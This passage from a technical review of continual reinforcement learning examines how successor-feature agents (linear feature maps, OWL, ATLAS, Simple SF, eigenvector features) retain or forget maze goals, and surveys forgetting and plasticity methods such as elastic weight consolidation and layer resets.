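A separate store is of little use if the features it depends on change their meaning, as when the two features in the corridor switched places. An early attempt to solve this problem came from Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments*. Their agent learns its base features from camera images. When it moves to a new maze, it continues training the same network, so the features change. At the same time, it learns a matrix B for each earlier maze that recovers the old features from the new ones:

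φ_old ≈ B φ_new

To act in an earlier maze, the agent computes its current features, multiplies them by the matrix for that maze, and passes the result to the successor features and reward weights it stored for that maze. In the corridor, B would swap the two numbers back. The matrix can recover only information that the new features still contain, so training it also pushes the network to keep that information. This training in principle requires data from the old mazes, but the mazes were similar enough that data from the current one worked.

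The researchers trained a simulated robot in one maze, moved it to another, then returned it to the first and tested it there from 50 random starting positions. They compared it with a DQN that continued training in the second maze. Maze 2 was maze 1 with extra walls. Maze 4 had different objects from maze 3, and its goal was in a hidden corner instead of an open area.

| Agent | Training | Successes in the first maze, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
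|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Maze 1, then 2 | 50 → 50 | 6.4 → 6.8 |
| DQN | Maze 1, then 2 | 50 → 48 | 6.2 → 15.0 |
| Successor features | Maze 3, then 4 | 50 → 50 | 13.5 → 13.8 |
| DQN | Maze 3, then 4 | 50 → 4 | 11.8 → 460.5 |

This is direct evidence of retention, because the researchers tested the same agents in the same maze before and after training them in another. The comparison with the DQN is less informative, because the agent with successor features used the parts it had stored for the current maze, while the DQN had only one set of action values for both mazes. Zhang and colleagues also trained a DQN that kept its image-processing layers fixed. They didn't retest it in the old maze, because its original network was unchanged, so it would have retained everything. But it learned the new maze more slowly than the agent with successor features, so the linear maps had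 the advantage of letting the agent keep adapting its features without losing the old task.

Each of these sequences had only two mazes, so it's unclear how well the matrices would work after many changes. The group also transferred an agent from simulated depth images to images from a robot in a real maze. It performed well after about 60,000 steps, equivalent to eight hours of driving, and learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch. They didn't report retesting it in the simulated maze, so the experiment shows transfer but not retention.

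### Two goals behind the same observation

Even an agent with perfect features needs some way to identify the current goal. Suppose a replay buffer for the five-cell maze contains equal numbers of transitions from when the goal was at L2 and when it was at R2. The step into each end then has a reward of 1 in half the records and 0 in the other half. A Q-learner trained on this buffer learns a value of 0.5 for each of those steps and 0.45 for both moves from the junction, so its values favor neither direction. A single vector of reward weights fitted to the same records would have the same problem.

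Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, studied tasks that require different actions from the same observation. They call this conflict "interference", a narrower use of the word than usual, and distinguish it from forgetting. An agent that ignores the task's identity would fail even if it practised both tasks together and forgot nothing. In their demonstration, a pendulum had to point 90° to one side in the first task and 90° to the other side in the second. A single network that replayed experience from both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, halfway between the two goals.

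Their alternative, OWL, is a network with shared early layers and a separate linear output layer, or head, for each task. When a new task begins, the agent starts training a new head and empties its replay buffer. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to shared weights that were important for earlier tasks. The heads predict action values rather than successor features, so OWL separates the goals from one another but does not separate reward from dynamics.

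OWL is told which task it is on during training but not during testing. At test time, it treats the choice of head as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. At each step, the agent samples a head, acts on that head's values, and computes the temporal-difference error between the head's prediction and what happened. In later steps, the agent is more likely to choose heads with small errors.

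Kessler and colleagues tested OWL in small gridworld mazes, each with a wall that has one gap. The agent sees only the area around it, so several mazes can look the same at the start. It trained on five mazes for 750,000 steps each and went through the sequence three times. A second set replaced two of the mazes with ones that have a door and a key. The table shows final scores over 10 runs, where 1 is the best possible.

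| Agent | Five wall mazes | Three wall mazes, two with doors |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with replay | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told which task it is on | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing its own head | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without the penalty, told the task | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Separate head and separate replay buffer for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the wall mazes, OWL scored 0.85 with the correct head, while an agent that kept a buffer for every task and could keep rehearsing them scored 0.99. Kessler and colleagues attribute this gap to forgetting in the shared layers. Removing the penalty lowered OWL's score to 0.45, which supports their explanation. OWL scored 0.26 lower when it chose its own head than when it was given the correct one. In the set with doors, choosing its own head did not measurably lower its score, and nearly all the loss occurred even with the correct head. Separate heads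 therefore resolve conflicting goals but protect only the last layer.

Choosing heads with the bandit worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. The difference was just short of significance in the wall mazes (p = 0.06) and was not significant in the set with doors. OWL also solved up to 40% of single-wall mazes it had never seen, about four times as many as the single network with replay. Choosing heads at random also worked well in these unseen mazes, perhaps because switching between policies helps an agent get past obstacles that would stop a single policy.

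### A map that grows with the maze

*ATLAS* (Lawlor and Brown, August 2026) introduced a method of the same name that separates knowledge by place instead of by reward. As the agent moves, it adds a node to a graph whenever it is far enough from every existing node, and it draws a directed link between nodes it visits in succession. The nodes' spatial positions never change, so learning in one part of the maze can't disturb the map of another. Every 30 episodes, the agent computes successor features for the whole graph using the matrix inverse (I − γT)⁻¹, where T contains the transition probabilities along the links. When the goal moves, the agent updates the reward weights.

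In ATLAS, the successor features only help choose a destination. The agent then finds the shortest route through the graph by breadth-first search, and a small neural network produces the movements from one node to the next. How well ATLAS returns to an old goal therefore depends mainly on the graph and the movement network, and provides little evidence about whether successor features learned for one goal are retained after the agent learns another.

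Lawlor and Brown moved the goal from A to B and back to A in three settings, with five runs in each of the two main ones. In a continuous maze, when the goal returned to A, the agent reached it slightly sooner than it had the first time, but its performance was lower on average and more erratic. They attribute this to partial forgetting in the movement network, which all goals share. Their claim that decoupling the map from the reward avoids catastrophic forgetting entirely is therefore too strong for the complete agent.

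In a gridworld with four rooms and 100,000 steps per stage, the agent needed 25,000 steps to find goal B consistently and 20,000 to find goal A again. It earned more at A than it had the first time, with almost no variation between runs. But A took only 5,000 fewer steps than the new goal, so most of the speed probably came from knowing the maze rather than remembering A. Lawlor and Brown also reset the share of random actions to 50% at every change, which signaled the change to the agent and made it explore a lot.

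In the third setting, a locked room opened during the second stage and created a shortcut to A. When A returned, the agent used the shortcut and did better than before. This shows that it could add new links to its map without losing old ones, but the maze had also become easier, so the higher return can't be attributed to better memory alone.

The comparisons don't show whether ATLAS forgets less than other methods. In the three-stage experiments, the comparison agents failed to learn even the first goal in the time available, and Lawlor and Brown say measuring their forgetting would be pointless. In a longer experiment, the goal moved once after 700,000 steps, and DQN and PPO didn't recover in the remaining 300,000. This result shows only that they adapted slowly to the second goal. The paper calls it catastrophic forgetting, but the first goal never returned, so the experiment couldn't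 test whether the agents had forgotten it.

One ablation supports the idea of fixed storage. When the researchers let the nodes move, removed old links and made all links two-way, as in the standard version of this kind of graph, nodes drifted into walls and the agent couldn't consistently reach even the first goal.

### More accurate successor features

Poor estimates can make a library useless even if the agent never overwrites it. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) changed how the agent learns its successor features from the temporal-difference error. This error is φ + γψ(s′, b) − ψ(s, a), where b is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. Ordinary training treats the first two terms as a fixed target and adjusts only ψ(s, a). The full-gradient method adjusts both ψ(s,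 a) and ψ(s′, b) to reduce the squared error. When transitions are random, using a single sampled next state gives a biased result, and averaging the target over N next states divides the bias by N.

The agent has one network per task and chooses among them using generalised policy improvement. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one. The researchers trained the agent on the tasks in sequence and then tested it on all of them. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a four-room gridworld with six reward settings and a robot arm with four targets. The training figures are total rewards, and the final figures are average returns per episode.

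| Agent | Gridworld, training | Gridworld, final | Arm, training | Arm, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 341 | 0.03 | 64,996 | 33.9 |
| Ordinary successor features | 500 | 0.41 | 84,135 | 38.7 |
| Full-gradient successor features | 1,365 | 3.38 | 85,328 | 71.7 |
| Full-gradient, tasks in random order at every step | 990 | 2.92 | 79,616 | 68.5 |

In three continuous mazes with eight goals each, the full-gradient method's final return was 24–39% higher than that of ordinary successor features. Its squared error at the end of training was also smaller, by a factor of 46 in the gridworld and 22 with the arm.

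The final performance is good, but Shrirao and colleagues didn't report how well each agent did on a task immediately after learning it. In the gridworld, the agent with ordinary successor features earned little even during training, so its low final score may have nothing to do with forgetting. The robot-arm results are more suggestive of forgetting. The two kinds of successor features earned nearly the same reward in training, but the ordinary ones scored only about half as much in the final test. The agent updates an old network whenever generalised policy improvement selects it, and these updates could have damaged the network. Alternatively, the old networks could have been intact but overestimated some values, so the agent chose the wrong one.

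The last row of the table gives indirect evidence that the full-gradient method forgot little. The agent that switched tasks at every step never went long without practising any of them, but it did no better in the final test than the agent that learned them one after another. Replay probably helped. The agents with successor features kept their buffers of 200,000 transitions, which were large enough to hold everything they experienced in the gridworld or with the arm, while the researchers emptied the DQN's buffer whenever the task changed.

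### Memory, labels and choosing the right store

The methods differ in how much they store and how much help they need.

| Method | Added for each new task | Signal when the task changes | Told the task when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with generalised policy improvement (object maze) | A set of successor features and reward weights | Yes | No, it relearns the reward weights |
| Bayesian successor representation (puddle maze) | Nothing once all its maps are in use | No | No |
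| Linear maps between features | A matrix, reward weights, and a successor-feature network or output layer | Yes | Yes |
| OWL | A linear head, and a record of which shared weights to protect | Yes | No |
| ATLAS | Nothing, but the graph grows with the area explored | Yes, through the reset of exploration | No, it relearns the reward weights |
| Full-gradient successor features | A complete network and reward weights | Yes | Yes |

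A library of policies quickly takes up more memory and computation as it grows. In the object-collecting maze, the Q-learner used 113 inputs and four actions, so it had 452 weights. The agent with successor features needed that many for each of four base features in every task, so after 250 tasks it had 452,000 weights, a thousand times as many. It also had to evaluate every stored policy at each step. In Zhang and colleagues' network, which has 512 base features, each translation matrix contains about 262,000 numbers. The Bayesian agent's four maps have about 66,000 entries in total for an 8 × 8 maze, regardless of the number of goals.

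To make a library more practical, Barreto and colleagues suggest using the distance between reward weights to limit its size, and a rise in the reward-prediction error to detect a change of task. They tested neither in this experiment. Detecting a change this way would be difficult in a maze with a single goal, because most steps bring no reward before or after the change. The agent would notice only when it reached the old goal and found no reward, or came across the new goal by chance.

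To choose among its stored policies, an agent with successor features can compare them all on the same reward weights. OWL can't do this, because each head predicts the reward for its own goal. At the junction of the five-cell maze, a head for L2 and a head for R2 would both predict 0.9, wherever the goal was. Kessler and colleagues found that picking the head with the highest predicted value failed, so they used prediction errors instead.

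Kessler and colleagues point out that a head trained on a task with rare rewards tends to have small prediction errors everywhere, so the bandit may choose it too often. The Bayesian successor representation instead uses smoothed rewards to choose a map, but these arrive three steps late and stay at zero until the agent comes near a reward or a puddle. Until then, an agent could take the wrong route even if it had a perfect copy of the right map.

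## Experiments with one shared network learning from images

An agent can protect old maps and policies by storing them separately, but an agent that learns from pictures of a maze often has only one network. In Simple SF, the method of Chua and colleagues, a convolutional encoder (a stack of image-processing layers) turns an 84 × 84 picture into 256 numbers. These numbers, scaled to a length of 1, are the base features φ. Only the reward weights w are outside the network. A second stack of layers takes w and the same 256 numbers and outputs the successor features ψ for each action.

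The same network weights have to serve every goal. Learning a route to one corner adjusts the encoder, which can change φ and ψ in every cell.

### How learned features collapse

The usual loss for successor features is half the squared length of the temporal-difference error, φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a). When a designer supplies the base features φ, the network has different targets for different cells. But if the network also has to learn φ, it can reduce the error to zero by giving every cell the same features.

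Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network outputs base features of (0.6, 0.8) for every cell and successor features of (6, 8) for every cell and action. The error for each step is then

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.9 × (6, 8) − (6, 8) = (0, 0)

The loss is zero, although the features contain no information about where the agent is. Chua and colleagues prove the general case. If φ and ψ are the same everywhere and φ = (1 − γ)ψ, then

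φ + γψ − ψ = (1 − γ)ψ + γψ − ψ = 0

This constant solution is called representation collapse. Scaling φ to a length of 1 rules out all-zero features but does not prevent collapse. The proof ignores the last step of an episode, where there is no next state and the constant solution normally has a large error. But such steps are rare in a maze, and collapse also happened in practice in the two-room gridworld, where the successor features of different states became almost identical.

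When every cell has the same features, w has to predict the same reward everywhere, so the agent can't tell the goal from any other cell. Someone looking only at the return could easily mistake this collapse for forgetting.

Earlier methods prevent collapse by adding requirements or a separate training phase. Chua and colleagues compared Simple SF with five agents that use these methods and with a double DQN, a DQN variant that chooses the next action with one copy of the network and estimates its value with another to reduce overestimation.

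| Comparison agent | How it avoids collapse |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Predicts the next image from φ and the action, so φ has to describe the image |
| Orthogonality | Pushes the base features of randomly chosen states apart, while keeping those of successive states similar |
| Random features | Never trains φ |
| Pre-training (APS) | Learns by exploring without rewards before the tasks begin |
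| Three losses | Adds the usual successor-feature loss to the two losses of Simple SF |
| Double DQN | Has no successor features |

### Two losses and a blocked gradient

Simple SF doesn't use the usual loss at all. It trains on an error in predicted reward and an error in predicted value:

L_w = ½ (r − φ(s′)·w)²

L_ψ = ½ (y − ψ(s, a, w)·w)², where y = r + γ max ψ(s′, a′, w)·w

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and a target network supplies the successor features in y. The reward loss L_w changes only w, while the value loss L_ψ changes ψ and the encoder, and therefore φ.

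Constant features no longer give a loss of zero. If φ and ψ were the same everywhere, every action would have the same value, v. A step without reward would require v = γv, and so v = 0, but a step onto the goal would require v = 1.

This protection depends on the agent receiving some reward. If the replay buffer is emptied when the goal changes, it contains only rewards of 0 until the agent finds the new goal. A network that values everything at 0 then satisfies both losses, so they do the least to preserve the features during this search, when the agent most needs them.

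The reward loss could also damage the features if it trained them. Most steps in a maze bring no reward, so a network can predict reward fairly well by pushing its features towards zero and ignoring the goal. Chua and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which keeps the reward loss from changing the features, φ. In a 3D maze with four rooms, agents without the stop-gradient learned less well.

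The reward still reaches the encoder through the target y, so the base features shift when the goal moves. The weights w then have to fit features that are changing, and each change in w alters the input the network uses to compute ψ.

Simple SF also learns an incomplete description of the layout. The gradient of the value loss with respect to ψ(s, a) is −(y − ψ·w)w, so an update can correct ψ only in the direction of w. In the three-cell corridor with the reward at C, w is (0, 1). A version of Simple SF with a table instead of a network would learn the discounted arrivals at C correctly but never update those at B. If the estimates for B started at 0, they would stay at 0, and the agent would value cell A at 0 instead of 1 when the reward moved to B and w became (1, 0).

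Chua and colleagues prove that, when the reward predictions are accurate, this gradient is roughly the usual successor-feature gradient projected onto w. They conclude that minimising their losses produces true successor features. The projection supports only the weaker conclusion that the features are right for the current reward. In a real network, w has 256 entries and the layers are shared, so ψ changes in other directions too. ψ's rank correlation of about 0.33 with the true successor representation suggests that it captures part of the layout, but minimising the losses doesn't require learning the rest.

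### Mazes and simulated bodies

Chua and colleagues trained each agent on two tasks in turn. In the mazes, the agents then repeated both tasks. The agents learned only from images. Every experiment used five random seeds.

| Experiment | What changes between the tasks | Steps per task | Does the first task return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D maze with a central wall | The goal and the gap in the wall | 1 million | Yes |
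| 2D maze with two L-shaped walls | The goal | 1 million | Yes |
| 3D Four Rooms | The rewards of two boxes | 5 million | Yes |
| Four Rooms with two slippery rooms | The rewards of two boxes | 5 million | Yes |
| Four Rooms, slippery only in the second task | The floor of two rooms | 5 million | Yes |
| MuJoCo | Running direction, speed or body | 2 million | No |

The maze with L-shaped walls is the clearest test of a changed reward, because its layout stays the same. To reach either goal, the agent must go through a single central passage, north for the goal on the left and south for the goal on the right, so the correct action in the passage reverses whenever the goal moves. In the maze with a central wall, the gap in the wall moves too, so even perfect successor features would need relearning.

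In Four Rooms, touching the green box gives a reward of 1 and touching the yellow box gives a reward of −1. The second task swaps these rewards. The agent sees only what is in front of it, but each room has its own textures. On a slippery floor, a random action sometimes replaces the one the agent chose.

In the physics simulator MuJoCo, the agents first learned to run forwards while controlling a figure called the half-cheetah. The second task was to run backwards, run faster, or control a different figure, the walker.

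Successor features may handle swapped rewards better than a moved goal. Suppose the five-cell maze has a reward of 1 at L2 and −1 at R2, and the agent has learned to go to L2. After a swap, with the old successor features and the correct new weights, going left from the junction has a value of −0.9 and going right has a value of −0.729. The agent therefore turns right, and at R1 it continues to R2 and collects the reward. When the reward simply moved from L2 to R2, both moves from the junction had a value of 0 and the agent was stuck. The swap helps because the penalty at the old goal makes the agent move away from it, but in Four Rooms, moving away from the green box doesn't always lead to the yellow one.

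### Retention, learning speed and total return

Chua and colleagues report almost all returns as curves, so their findings are mostly rankings of agents. In their main comparison, they emptied the replay buffer at every change of task and plotted cumulative return. Simple SF matched or outperformed the other agents in the maze with a central wall and in Four Rooms, and its advantage was clearest in the later tasks. Agents with extra requirements on their base features often learned poorly. On a single task, Simple SF performed about as well as DQN, which suggests that its later lead came from what it carried over between tasks rather than from learning faster in general.

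Another set of runs kept the buffer when the task changed. The buffer held 100,000 transitions, so the last ones from the old task were gone 10% of the way through each million-step stage in the 2D mazes and 2% of the way through each stage in Four Rooms. The results for the 2D mazes were more mixed.

| Maze, with the buffer kept | Agent sees its surroundings | Agent sees the whole maze |
|---|---|---|
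| L-shaped walls | Simple SF relearned faster than the others | Simple SF was level with DQN, and the orthogonality agent was slightly ahead |
| Central wall | Simple SF was about level with the others | Simple SF was best, with the orthogonality agent close behind |

The orthogonality agent started slowly in the maze with L-shaped walls but did better than Simple SF when the tasks were repeated. An experimenter who tested each task only once would not have seen this advantage.

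Of all these results, Simple SF's fast relearning in the maze with L-shaped walls comes closest to evidence of retention. The layout didn't change, and the agents encountered each goal twice. But Chua and colleagues had no control agent that skipped the first stage, so the advantage could have come from knowing the layout.

The total return is weaker evidence, because fast learning of new goals can hide the forgetting of old ones.

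The MuJoCo experiments don't measure retention, because the agents never returned to the first task. Simple SF did better than its competitors on both tasks in all three versions, which shows that it learned and adapted well. But an agent that completely forgot how to run forwards after learning to run backwards would have earned the same scores.

The slippery mazes mainly tested whether the agents could learn at all. When the chance of a slip was 0.3 or more, Simple SF was the only agent with successor features that learned the second task effectively. The second task is the first with the boxes' rewards exchanged, so an agent that learned only the first probably suffered from negative transfer. Confirming this would require a control agent trained on the second task from scratch.

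Two of the comparison agents had problems that are weak evidence about memory. The agent with three losses was unstable in the 2D mazes and slow in Four Rooms. The pre-trained agent originally found w by least squares, which gives the best-fitting weights for a batch of records in one calculation. Chua and colleagues found this far too sensitive to which records were in the batch, especially when rewards were rare. If a batch contains no reward, the fit can set w to zero. Restoring the old weights by regression on a few rewards is quick in theory but was difficult in these experiments.

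Chua and colleagues say on their project page that Simple SF reduces interference "and to a lesser extent, forgetting". The experiments support this description better than the stronger claim that the method prevents forgetting.

### The same maze with eigenvector features

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues adapted the maze with L-shaped walls to test successor features that an agent can compute rather than learn. They removed the lava tiles and let the agents move in the four compass directions instead of turning and stepping forward. Every episode started in a random cell, and the two goals alternated over four stages of 250,000 steps. They ran each agent with five seeds.

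DQN and Simple SF received a picture of the maze from above. The other two agents, one offline and one online, used eigenvectors of a random walk as base features, so each successor feature was a base feature times a known constant. The offline agent's features came from a random walk of a million steps, as long as the whole experiment. A network then learned to produce these features from pictures of every cell, and the researchers froze it before the agent began its tasks. The online agent instead recorded the transitions it observed, built its first features from them after 5,000 steps and rebuilt the features every 1,000 steps. It received the number of its cell rather than a picture.

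Both eigenvector agents came close to the maximum return early in the first task and stayed there except for brief drops when the goal moved. DQN and Simple SF also learned the first goal but lost most of their return at each change.

The eigenvector agents carried a single vector w from task to task and overwrote it each time, so they did not directly retain the old goals. They did retain the layout, and could quickly relearn a goal from it. In the offline agent, a new goal could not damage the base features, because their training had ended.

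A further test with the online agent shows that earlier goals can affect an agent's map even without a shared network. The agent normally recorded only whether it had ever made a transition, and it performed better this way than when it counted how often it had made each one. An agent that acts greedily most of the time repeats its routes to the goal, so the counts, and the features built from them, reflect where earlier goals were.

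Côté-Gauthier and colleagues caution that the comparison should be read "as a bound rather than as a head-to-head result" because their agents had privileged information. The offline agent started with a complete and correct description of the maze. The online agent had to discover the layout but always knew which cell it was in, whereas DQN and Simple SF had to learn to recognise cells from images.

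### Why Simple SF looks better in one study

The studies contradict each other less than their results suggest, because they compared Simple SF with different agents. Chua and colleagues compared it with DQN and other ways of learning successor features from images. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues compared it with agents that had a nearly ideal map, so Simple SF can perform far worse than those agents and still be the best of the methods Chua and colleagues tested.

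Their results also agree where the experiments overlap most. Chua and colleagues found that Simple SF performed about as well as DQN when the agent could see the whole maze with L-shaped walls. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues used only this kind of view and also found that the two agents behaved similarly. In the earlier study, Simple SF had a clear advantage in this maze when the agent saw only its surroundings, a view the later study didn't test.

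The settings for the maze with L-shaped walls differed in several other ways.

| | Chua and colleagues | Côté-Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per goal | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Replay buffer at a change of goal | Kept or emptied | Emptied |
| Random actions | Decay over 20,000 steps | Fall to 10% by step 25,000 and never rise again |
| Base features in Simple SF | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate of w in Simple SF | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
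| Main score | Total return or average return per episode | Return during training |
| Shaded bands | Standard deviation | Standard error |

Training length alone could considerably change how well an agent seems to recover. Both versions of Simple SF updated their network every 16 steps, which gives about 62,000 updates per goal in the longer experiment and 15,000 in the shorter one. An agent that earned nothing for 100,000 steps after each change and the maximum from then on would lose 10% of the available reward in the longer experiment and 40% in the shorter one, even though it recovered equally fast in both.

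The scores add to this effect, because a temporary loss appears as a deep drop on a plot of current return but only as a flatter stretch in a rising line on a plot of total return. Chua and colleagues' main figures therefore make the drops less visible, although their curves of average return still contain the information. The later study's bands also show standard error rather than standard deviation. With five seeds, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so the same spread between runs looks much narrower.

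Removing the lava probably doesn't explain Simple SF's poor result. Chua and colleagues describe the reward as 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, so lava could not have lowered an agent's score directly, and a maze without it should be no harder to explore. Removing the lava mattered more for the eigenvector agents, which can fail when a maze contains penalties.

Exploration may have mattered more, since an agent that takes only 10% of its actions at random can be slow to find a new goal. Chua and colleagues report how long the share of random actions takes to decay, but not whether the decay restarts with each task. If it did, their agents would have found new goals much more easily. But all four agents in the later study had the same exploration schedule, and the eigenvector agents coped with it.

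These agents may have coped because they could quickly unlearn the old reward. They updated w after every step, with a learning rate of 0.003. Both studies used the Adam optimiser for w, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore roughly limit how far a weight can move in 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Learning rate of w | Updates in 1,000 steps | Largest change in a weight |
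|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF, Chua and colleagues, 2D mazes | 0.0001 | about 62 | 0.006 |
| Simple SF, Chua and colleagues, Four Rooms | 0.001 | about 62 | 0.06 |
| Simple SF, Côté-Gauthier and colleagues | 0.00001 | about 62 | 0.0006 |
| Eigenvector agents | 0.003 | 1,000 | 3 |

The features of the two kinds of agent have different scales, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the others. But for Simple SF, we can estimate the minimum time w needs to adapt. Its base features have a length of 1, so if there are n of them and each weight changes by at most m, the predicted reward changes by at most m√n. With 128 features, m has to be at least 0.088 for the predicted reward at a new goal to rise from 0 to 1. At a rate of 0.00001 per update, this takes about 8,800 updates, or 141,000 steps, more than half of the time the agent had with each goal. With the settings for the 2D mazes in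 the earlier study, the minimum is 10,000 steps, or 1% of a stage.

These figures assume that the features of the new goal don't change in the meantime. Simple SF can still learn when w changes slowly, because the value loss uses the real reward, not the predicted one. The network can fit the new values by changing ψ and the encoder while w stays almost the same. But Simple SF then works much like a DQN whose last layer hardly changes, so the adaptation has to happen in the shared layers, where an update can damage other knowledge. This may be why Simple SF did no better than DQN in the later study.

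Côté-Gauthier and colleagues had some reason to choose a low learning rate for w, since Chua and colleagues write that w generally needs a lower rate than the network. But Chua and colleagues didn't follow this advice in their mazes. Their network's rate was 0.0001, and the rate for w was 0.0001 in the 2D mazes and 0.001 in Four Rooms. The rate for w was lower than the network's only in MuJoCo, at 0.00001.

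*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) used different learning rates for the reward weights in different tasks. The rates were as low as 0.000000001 for simulated bodies whose mass drifted while the reward stayed the same, and 0.001 in a Four Rooms maze with swapped rewards. Learning these weights slowly does little harm when the reward is constant, but it seems a poor choice when the goal moves.

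The published data can't show how much each of these differences contributed, because Simple SF and the eigenvector agents differed in information, learning rates, update frequency and use of a replay buffer all at once. The map prepared in advance can't explain the difference in performance, since the online agent had no such map and did nearly as well as the offline agent. Slow learning of the reward weights w can't be the only cause of such losses, because DQN has no reward weights and still lost most of its return.

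An additional run could give Simple SF the faster reward weights on the 250,000-step schedule to test the effect of the learning rate. Another could give it the offline agent's frozen encoder to test how much of the loss comes from changes in the base features.

### What the drops show about forgetting

The sharp drops in return for DQN and Simple SF do not by themselves show forgetting, because the return also fell at the first change of goal. At that point the agents had never been rewarded at the second location, so they had nothing to forget about it.

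The training schedule made a drop even more likely. DQN paused training for 5,000 steps after each change, which is at least 12 episodes because episodes were limited to 400 steps. Simple SF used the same replay settings, but the eigenvector agents corrected their reward weights after every step.

This pause covers only 2% of each stage, so it can't explain a long recovery. A slow recovery could come from damaged features, reward weights that adapt slowly, or difficulty finding the goal, and the return curve looks much the same in all three cases. The frozen-agent test, with the old reward weights restored or re-estimated, would help distinguish these causes, but neither study ran it.

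The later study allows a simpler check because the conditions were the same on both visits to the second goal. If Simple SF recovered much faster on the second visit, it kept something useful from the first. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues report the size of the drops but not the recovery times for the two visits.

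## Experiments in which conditions change gradually

Unlike a sudden change in the goal's location, a gradual increase in the floor's slipperiness has no single moment that separates the old task from the new one. An agent therefore can't store a copy of its successor features at the end of each task, and an experimenter can't fill in a table of scores with one row per stage. The experimenter can still test whether the agent copes better when the floor returns to an earlier degree of slipperiness.

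Changing dynamics are also a harder test of successor features. Suppose each move in the three-cell corridor now fails with probability 0.45, leaving the agent where it is. The discounted arrivals at C fall from 1 to 0.92 for an agent starting at B, and from 0.9 to 0.77 for one starting at A. The reward weights (0, 1) are still right because the reward is still at C. The agent has to correct its successor features, as it does after a new wall.

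### Slippery rooms and bodies that change mass

Chua and colleagues studied this problem in their 2026 work on fast and slow successor features, using Simple SF as the base learner. They used two kinds of environment and ran every agent with five seeds.

The first experiment used the slippery 3D Four Rooms maze from the Simple SF experiments, but all four rooms were now slippery and the probability of a slip followed a noisy wave between 0 and 0.45. The two boxes still swapped rewards, and the agent still met each arrangement twice, so it combined a gradual change in the dynamics with an abrupt change in the reward.

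In the second experiment, four simulated bodies (half-cheetah, walker, quadruped and humanoid) learned to walk or run forwards over 2 million training steps. Their mass followed a similar wave and changed every ten episodes. According to the listed settings, each episode lasted 10,000 steps, so the mass changed only about 20 times in a run. The successor-feature agent's replay buffer held a million transitions, half the run, so it trained on transitions from many different masses at once.

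The agents never observed the slip probability or the mass. The comparison agents without successor features were a double DQN for the maze and TD3, a method for continuous actions, for the bodies. The researchers combined these agents with methods that either protect old knowledge or restore the capacity to learn.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which OWL used for its shared layers, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After training on task A, the method saves the network's weights, θ\*, and estimates how much each one matters. During training on task B, it penalises movement away from the saved values:

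L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the network's output is to weight i. Squared gradients give an estimate of Fᵢ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs for important weights.

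Suppose a weight θ was 1 after task A, and the loss on task B is ½θ², which alone would pull it to 0. With the penalty, the weight settles at λF/(1 + λF), which is 0.9 if λF is 9 and 0.09 if λF is 0.1. An important weight therefore hardly moves, while an unimportant one moves most of the way to the best value for task B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on ten Atari games one at a time, with returns to earlier games. They scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Agents trained without a penalty for changing the weights important to earlier games scored below 1 in total across all ten games, while agents trained with the penalty learned to play several.

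The original version of elastic weight consolidation must be told when a task ends, and its penalties accumulate until the network can learn little more. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) proposed an online version that keeps a single running total of each weight's importance, F\* ← γF\* + F, where F is the importance measured on the latest task and γ is below 1. It ties the weights to their most recent saved values, so older tasks gradually lose their protection. Schwarz and colleagues consider this useful because a network of fixed size has to forget something to make room for new learning.

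Chua and colleagues recomputed the importance of each weight every 10,000 steps, which removes the need for task boundaries. If they also updated the saved weights on that schedule, the penalty kept the network close to its recent weights. Such a penalty slows all change but doesn't preserve what the network learned under any particular earlier condition.

### Resetting layers and little-used units

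Resetting methods address loss of plasticity. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed giving the network's last few layers new random weights at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer so that the network can relearn from it. This raised the score of one agent, SPR, from 0.38 to 0.48. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the benefit depends strongly on the interval between resets.

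Chua and colleagues tested two gentler variants. One was plasticity injection, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023). It freezes the last layer, h, and adds two identical new layers, h₁ and h₂:

output = h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x)

The new layers cancel each other out at first, so the agent's predictions don't change. From then on, only h₁ learns. The researchers added these layers once, halfway through training.

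The other was Dohare and colleagues' continual backprop, which replaces individual units. It scores each unit by a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Units with low scores get new random weights, provided they have had enough time to become useful.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that PPO with continual backprop kept controlling the ant-like robot almost as well as it had at the start, as the floor's friction changed.

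### Copies that change at different speeds

Synaptic consolidation keeps several copies of each parameter in a chain, and only the first copy, u₁, determines what the agent does. It doesn't require a saved task or importance scores. The neuroscientists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi devised the model to explain how synapses retain memories. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) illustrates it with a row of beakers joined by tubes, where the level of liquid in each beaker is the value of one copy. The beakers get wider and the tubes narrower along the row, so the levels at the far end change slowly.

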